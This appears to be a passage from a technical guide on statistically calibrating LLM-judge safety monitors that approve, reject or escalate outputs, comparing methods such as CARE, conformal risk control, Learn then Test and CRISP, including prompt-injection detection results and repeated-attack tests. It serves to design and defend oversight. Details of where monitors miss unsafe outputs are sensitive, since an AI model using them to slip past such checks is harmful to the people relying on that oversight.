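Recalibrating on the new labels that human reviewers produce each day can break the guarantee, because reviewers label only the outputs that the system escalated. The unsafe outputs it approved never enter the new calibration set, so the set contains no unsafe scores below the current t_U, and the new t_U can only stay the same or rise.

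In the running example, the unsafe outputs in the review queue score between 0.855 and 1.645. If the team sets t_U so that 5% of these scores fall below it, t_U moves to 0.92 and the actual false approval rate rises to 5.7%. If the team repeats this with each new queue and keeps t_S fixed, the actual rate reaches 10.9% after ten rounds, even though the rate measured on the new labels is 5% in every round.

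Labelling the automatically rejected outputs too would speed up the drift. The new t_U would then allow 5% of the unsafe outputs that score above the old t_U, which would bring the true rate to 9.75% after a single round. The team needs labels for the approved outputs instead.

A random audit of approved outputs can supply the missing labels. If people check 5% of approvals, each unsafe output they find gets a weight of 20, while an unsafe output from the review queue gets a weight of 1. In the running example, about 383 audits per 10,000 outputs would find just over one unsafe output on average, so a team would have to accumulate audits for a long time before the weighted threshold became stable. Without audits, no weighting can work, because the approved outputs had no chance of being labeled.

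### How CARE learns from selective review

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARE, a system that learns from selectively reviewed cases and corrects for the selection. CARE starts with any model that makes a yes-or-no decision and uses past human answers to adjust the model's probabilities. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar cases need similar corrections. CARE then sends a case to a human if the adjusted confidence is too low, or if a separate query policy selects it as useful for learning. The human's answer becomes the final decision and a new training label.

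To recalibrate, CARE fits several versions of the corrected model, leaving out a different group of labelled cases each time. Each omitted group provides errors on cases that its version did not train on, so the same labels can serve for both learning and calibration. CARE then works out how much each group should count:

1. It keeps a log of the query policy's decisions.
2. It imagines swapping the new case with past cases and recomputes how likely the logged decisions would have been in each order.
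3. It weights each group by the resulting probability that its representative case could have been in the new case's position.

If the policy never changes, the weights simplify to 1 divided by the chance of review, as in an audit. A case with a 10% chance of review counts ten times as much as one that humans always review. The replay extends this to a policy that changes as the system learns. The replay needs logged probabilities, not just a list of reviewed cases.

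Under the theorem, the probability of a wrong final decision at any fixed time is at most a chosen ε. The theorem assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution and that humans are always right, so it doesn't cover the new kinds of output or wrong labels described above. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues also departed from the theory by using one rule for both safety and learning queries, and by approximating the replay with a sample of shortened histories.

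CARE reportedly reduced human queries by 25% to 81% compared with other methods on four datasets covering driving collisions, hate speech, workplace hazards and robot instructions. On the driving data, with a 5% error target, CARE sent 26.6% of cases to a reference answer standing in for a human. A fixed conformal threshold on the original model's confidence sent 50.3%, including the 20% of cases set aside to calibrate it.

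CARE achieved part of that 47% reduction by using more of the permitted error. Its error rate was 4.36%, compared with 3.20% for the fixed threshold. At a 3% target, its error rate was 3.00% and it queried 37.7% of cases, so the reduction at roughly equal error was about 25%. CARE's error rate also sometimes exceeded its target, although the paper says it was always below. On the hate-speech data, the average was 1.02% at a 1% target for one model, and as high as 5.31% at a 5% target across eight models. These excesses are small, and the experiments that produced them don't exactly implement the theorem.

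CARE's guarantee covers errors on all cases together, so, like marginal coverage, it allows a false approval rate as high as ε/π. In the workplace data, 38% of the clips show a hazard, so the system can miss 13% of hazards and still have a 5% overall error rate. If only 5% of outputs were unsafe, it could approve all of them at the same error rate. Human answers count as correct in the overall error rate, so sending many safe cases to human review can also help meet the target without catching any more unsafe ones.

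Limiting false approvals to 5% of unsafe cases when 5% of all cases are unsafe would again require an overall target of 0.25%, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. At a target of 1%, CARE already queried 42% of the hate-speech cases with one of the models and 75% of the driving cases. Comparing a new case only with past unsafe cases might limit false approvals directly, but their theorem doesn't cover that version, and both the weights and the proof would have to change.

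## Would another error-control rule need fewer reviews?

Class-conditional calibration is one way to set the two thresholds on a judge's score. Other rules set them to minimise cost, to limit a different kind of loss, or to limit errors among the outputs that the system decides automatically. With a single score, all of these rules usually approve outputs below one threshold, reject those above the other and escalate those in between, so two rules with the same thresholds escalate the same outputs.

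If scores vary continuously, the two error rates determine the thresholds. In the running example, any threshold rule that approves exactly 5% of unsafe outputs and rejects exactly 5% of safe ones sends the same 1,462 outputs to review. A team can reduce reviews if its current calibration is stricter than its limits require, or if it finds a more informative score.

### Minimising total cost

Chow's rule, from 1970, assigns a cost of 1 to any wrong decision and a cost c to declining to decide, a loss that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. If reviewers are always right, the rule minimises

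P(automatic decision is wrong) + c × P(escalate).

Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe. For two classes, the solution in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) is to approve if p is below c, reject if p is above 1 − c, and escalate otherwise.

With c = 0.28, Chow's rule puts the thresholds in the running example at 2.05 and 2.80. Marginal calibration at 95% with empty sets escalated gives the same thresholds, and therefore the same 164 false approvals and 312 reviews. Cutting false approvals to 25 requires c = 0.019, at which a wrong decision counts as much as 52 reviews. False rejections carry the same weight, so the rule rejects almost nothing automatically and sends 2,306 outputs to review.

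An asymmetric band has separate costs for a false approval (c_A), a false rejection (c_R) and a review (c_H). It minimises

c_A × P(unsafe and approved) + c_R × P(safe and rejected) + c_H × P(escalate).

The best rule approves when p is below c_H/c_A and rejects when p is above 1 − c_H/c_R. If the first threshold is higher than the second, the best rule uses a single cut-off and never sends a case to review.

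*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* cites a proof that choosing the thresholds from the ROC curve is equivalent to Chow's rule with general costs, assuming accurate probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for each class.

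A team can also use these formulas in reverse to find how bad its error targets imply each kind of error is, relative to a review. With both error levels at 5%, the thresholds in the running example correspond to probabilities of 1.9% and 12.4%. These thresholds minimise expected loss if a false approval is as bad as 52 reviews and a false rejection is as bad as 1.14 reviews. The second figure looks too low for most uses, since it makes losing a safe output barely worse than reviewing it. Raising it to about 3.5 reviews moves the rejection threshold to 2.80, which reduces false rejections to 24 and increases reviews to 2,125.

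### When prevalence changes

Fixed costs and fixed error rates lead to different decisions when prevalence changes. The next table keeps the implied costs of 52 and 1.14 reviews and assumes the cost-based rule is always given the current prevalence. All numbers are per 10,000 outputs.

| Prevalence | Unsafe approved, 5% limits | Unsafe approved, fixed costs | Safe rejected, 5% limits | Safe rejected, fixed costs | Reviews, 5% limits | Reviews, fixed costs |
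|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 16 | 495 | 105 | 1,462 | 564 |
| 5% | 25 | 25 | 475 | 475 | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| 20% | 100 | 23 | 400 | 1,228 | 1,462 | 2,155 |

The cost-based rule keeps the number of unsafe approvals fairly steady by becoming stricter when unsafe outputs are common. At both 1% and 20% prevalence, its total cost is about a third lower than with the 5% limits. That is a good reason to use tuned costs when a team can assign costs to its errors and track prevalence. At 1% prevalence, however, the rule approves 16% of unsafe outputs, which is too many for a team that has promised to catch 95% of them.

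Tuning the cut-offs does not by itself give a finite-sample bound on the error rate. In the passport-photo study, two tuned cut-offs did about as well as class-conditional calibration, but their miss rate had no bound calculated in advance. A team can add a bound by testing the finished band on fresh unsafe examples. If the system approves at most eight of 300, the team can be 95% confident, by the binomial calculation used earlier, that the false approval rate is below 5%. A band with a true rate of 3% would pass this test a little less than half the time. The team also couldn't keep adjusting the band and retesting it on the same 300 examples.

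### Choosing which loss to limit

Conformal risk control generalises conformal prediction from missed labels to other losses between 0 and 1. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to set a threshold for stopping a language model while it is still writing. If R(t) is the expected loss at threshold t, and t̂ is the threshold chosen from calibration data, the guarantee is

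E[R(t̂)] ≤ ε,

where the average is over calibration sets. With n examples and an average calibration loss of R̂(t), the method picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × R̂(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Suppose the loss is 1 for each unsafe output that the system approves and 0 for each one it holds back. With 100 unsafe examples and ε = 5%, conformal risk control allows four approvals, since (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%. Class-conditional calibration also allows four, because it sets t_U at the fifth-lowest unsafe score. The two methods are the same for this loss, so conformal risk control saves no reviews.

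A rule that limits average loss is useful when some harms are worse than others. A team could set the loss at 1 for approving instructions for a weapon and 0.1 for approving a rude reply. The guarantee then limits average severity, but it doesn't separately limit how many weapon instructions the judge approves.

Learn then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2021, can limit several risks at once. It tests each candidate setting, such as a pair of thresholds, against the hypothesis that the setting breaks a limit. It keeps only the settings for which the data reject that hypothesis. If R_j is the j-th risk and α_j its limit, the guarantee is

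P(R_j(t̂) ≤ α_j for every j) ≥ 1 − δ.

Testing more settings makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method needs a correction, such as Bonferroni's. With 20 settings, δ = 5% and a 5% limit on false approvals, a setting that approved none of 100 unsafe examples would still fail. The team would need at least 117 unsafe examples for any setting to pass. For a single approval threshold, the team can avoid the correction by testing values from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. With a fine enough grid, this gives the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm.

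MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from a Python library, applies this kind of control to a judge that looks for invented facts. The scores are simulated, and half the answers contain invented facts. The targets are that 85% of approved answers are correct, 80% of rejected answers are false and at most 20% of answers are left undecided, all with 90% confidence. The chosen thresholds, 0.40 and 0.50, leave 7.7% of test answers undecided. Tuning without a statistical correction puts both thresholds at 0.40, which leaves no answers undecided and still meets all three targets on the test data. The correction therefore leaves 7.7% undecided in order to give 90% confidence, before testing, that the targets will be met.

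Both pairs approve below 0.40, so they have the same false approval rate, which is 6.4% under the simulated distributions. The limits in the example apply to the accuracy of each verdict, which depends on prevalence. If only 5% of answers were false, about 27% of the answers rejected above 0.50 would be false, far below the 80% target.

### Errors among decided outputs

Neyman-Pearson classification with indecisions, from Rava and Gang, limits the stricter error rates described earlier, which count only the outputs that received an automatic decision:

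P(approve | unsafe, decided) ≤ α_U and P(reject | safe, decided) ≤ α_S.

Both limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. The next table compares two invented policies on the same 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The policies use the same approval threshold, but Policy B has a higher rejection threshold.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs approved, rejected, escalated | 5, 85, 10 | 5, 45, 50 |
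| Safe outputs approved, rejected, escalated | 1,700, 60, 140 | 1,700, 10, 190 |
| False approval rate | 5/100 = 5% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Error rate among decided unsafe outputs | 5/90 = 5.6% | 5/50 = 10% |

Policy B approves the same five unsafe outputs and rejects 50 fewer safe ones, yet its selective error rate is almost twice as high. The only change for unsafe outputs is that 40 go to review instead of being rejected automatically. A team with a 6% limit on the selective error rate would have to rule out Policy B, even though it approves no more unsafe outputs.

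The two rates can move in opposite directions. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports tests on abalone data in which 8% of cases belong to the rare class. With equal error costs, raising the cap on undecided cases from 10% to 30% increased the undecided share of the rare class from 30% to 73%. Among the rare cases still decided, the share misclassified rose from 54% to 74%. But misclassified cases fell from about 38% to 20% of all rare cases, because far fewer were decided.

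Rava and Gang's calibration method may be useful even to teams that prefer another error rate. For each pair of thresholds, it counts the errors and correct decisions among the calibration examples in each class. A pair passes if the counts are strong enough evidence that both selective rates are below their limits. The method computes one critical value per class that covers all pairs, so searching more pairs doesn't require a stricter test. It then combines the decision regions of all passing pairs.

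The next table gives the average share of undecided cases under two versions of Learn then Test, using the same scores and the same 95% joint guarantee. One tests pairs in an order fixed beforehand, and the other uses Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni.

| Data and limit on both selective errors | Rava and Gang | Learn then Test, fixed order | Learn then Test, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curves 2 standard deviations apart, 10% | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
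| Two rings that touch but don't overlap, 10% | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Criminal reoffending records, 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| Criminal reoffending records, 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |

Choosing the right calibration method can therefore save many reviews when a team must set two thresholds with limited data. The rings had only 100 calibration examples per class, and testing in the fixed order often stopped before reaching threshold pairs that would have passed. With the normal curves, the fixed order was already good and the advantage almost disappeared. A method that tuned the thresholds to the observed error rates escalated less, but it broke at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of the repetitions with normal curves.

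### Agreement with human judgments

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, limit a different error. Their judges compare two answers and predict which one people prefer. The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with the human majority | judge decides) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. To measure confidence, the method shows the judge examples of several people's past preferences and averages its predictions over these simulated annotators. If a cheap judge is not confident enough, the system asks a stronger one. It abstains if none of them is confident enough, so "escalate" in the title means moving to another model, not to a human.

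With a 90% agreement target on pairs of summaries, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 alone with a tuned threshold decided 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot conversations, the full system reached over 80% agreement while deciding 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, limit the same kind of disagreement on average over calibration sets:

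P(judge is wrong | judge decides) ≤ α.

Their judge reads each pair of answers in both orders, and the method averages the two preference probabilities. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, the average moves towards 50% and the system becomes less likely to accept the verdict. Calibration accepts as many verdicts as possible while keeping the number of errors at least one below α times the number accepted. At α = 10%, 1,000 accepted calibration verdicts may include at most 99 errors. In the main tests, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, close to the 10% limit.

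One overall error rate makes sense for preferences, because wrongly choosing the first answer is no worse than wrongly choosing the second. But it does not limit errors on a rare unsafe class. In the table of 2,000 outputs, errors among all automatic decisions fall from 65/1,850 (3.5%) under Policy A to 15/1,760 (0.9%) under Policy B, but both policies let five unsafe outputs through.

### Choosing a prompt instead of a threshold

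Some judges return only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to threshold. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, choose the judge's instructions instead. For a prompt q, let R(q) be the share of malicious cases that the judge allows. The aim is to pass as many harmless cases as possible while ensuring that the chosen prompt q̂ satisfies

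P(R(q̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the same error that α_U limits, but the judge never escalates to a human.

The first procedure, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data and tests them on separate certification data. For each prompt, it counts the missed attacks and computes an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate, using a Bonferroni correction for the 20 prompts. Of the prompts whose bound is at most α, it picks the one that passes the most harmless cases.

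The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts over 20 rounds. One rewrite is meant to pass more harmless cases, and another to catch more attacks. Reusing the certification data this way would normally invalidate the bound, because later prompts could be overfitted to those examples. CRISP therefore limits what each check reveals to the search. It first computes a bound on the training data and, if that bound is low enough, checks it against the certification data. A successful check returns only the fact that it succeeded, while a failed one returns a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed budget.

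The next table gives CRISP's test results on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, which try to override a model's instructions. GPT-5.4-mini was the judge, and δ was 10%.

| Limit on missed attacks | BIPIA, attacks missed | BIPIA, harmless passed | Deepset, attacks missed | Deepset, harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

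CPS found no certifiable prompt in four of the 12 combinations of judge, dataset and limit, while CRISP found one in all 12. Sample size explains part of CPS's difficulty. Deepset had 149 malicious certification examples, so by the binomial formula CPS could certify a prompt at the 10% limit only if that prompt missed at most five of them, or 3.4%.

In two other tests, the judge read a model's answers, which is closer to what a safety judge does. With a 30% limit, CRISP missed 8% of answers that leaked a confidential system prompt, but passed only 60% of harmless ones. For answers that disclosed private information, it missed 22% and passed 96% of harmless ones. These limits are much looser than the 5% used for the running example.

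Jawad and colleagues also repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At the 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and the test miss rate was below the limit in all of them. The miss rate averaged 9%, less than half the limit, so a less conservative test might have passed more harmless cases.

The bound doesn't cover attackers who try repeatedly. In a separate test, an attacker could send up to 100 variants of each attack, and the prompt certified at 10% still let through no more than 7% of attacks. That is only two of 30 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 22%.

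The number of reviews depends on what the team does with blocked cases. If 5% of 10,000 inputs were malicious and people reviewed everything the judge blocked, the BIPIA prompt certified at 10% would lead to about 2,585 reviews, and the one certified at 20% to about 1,855. But a better prompt can reduce both kinds of error. With GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA, the prompt from ProTeGi, an ordinary prompt optimiser, missed 19% of attacks and passed 80% of harmless inputs, while the CRISP prompt at the 20% limit missed 11% and passed 86%.

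### Getting a more informative score

The choice of score can matter much more than the choice of guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for detecting wrong solutions to maths problems, with false alarms limited to about 30%. Scores from a separate verifier model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the generating model's token probabilities caught around half.

Extra evidence can also help. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge that is unsure whether an answer is correct searches the web and tries again before the system abstains, which lets the judge decide more cases at the same error target. The basic confidence bound applies to a fixed pair of thresholds, but the main method searches over many pairs, so the paper also reports a more conservative version with a Bonferroni correction.

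A second judge can also reduce reviews by adding information. Suppose a team averages the scores of two judges that are each as good as the one in the running example, and their errors within each class have a correlation of 0.5. The class means are then 2.9 standard deviations apart instead of 2.5. With both error levels at 5%, escalation falls from 14.6% to 5.7%. If the errors were independent, the team would need no reviews. Two versions of the same model would probably share many mistakes, so escalation would fall by less.

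### Matching the rule to the requirement

| What the team needs | What to limit or minimise | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Few unsafe outputs skip review, on average over calibrations | False approval rate | Class-conditional calibration |
| The threshold in use meets that limit with high confidence | False approval rate | Umbrella algorithm or Learn then Test |
| Automatic decisions are reliable within each class | Errors among decided outputs of that class | Neyman-Pearson classification with indecisions |
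| An approved output is unlikely to be unsafe | Unsafe share of approved outputs | Learn then Test, with calibration at the current prevalence |
| The judge gives only a yes or no | Missed unsafe cases | Risk-certified prompt optimisation |
| Errors and reviews cost as little as possible overall | Expected cost | Tuned asymmetric band |
| Automatic preference ratings match human ones | Disagreement among decided cases | *Trust or Escalate* or *SCOPE* |

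The main argument for a coverage target is that severe harms are hard to weigh against reviews. Suppose a false rejection counts as 3.5 reviews in the running example. Counting a false approval as 52 reviews gives a false approval rate of 5%. A weight ten times lower would raise the rate to 26%, and one ten times higher would lower it to 0.5%. With a coverage target, the team chooses this rate openly.

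The losses from false rejections and reviews are usually easier to estimate, so a team can combine the two approaches by setting t_U with class-conditional calibration and t_S by comparing those losses. In the running example, with t_U at 0.855, counting a false rejection as two reviews leads to about 2,000 reviews per 10,000 outputs. Counting it as ten reviews adds only about 230 more, so a rough estimate is enough.
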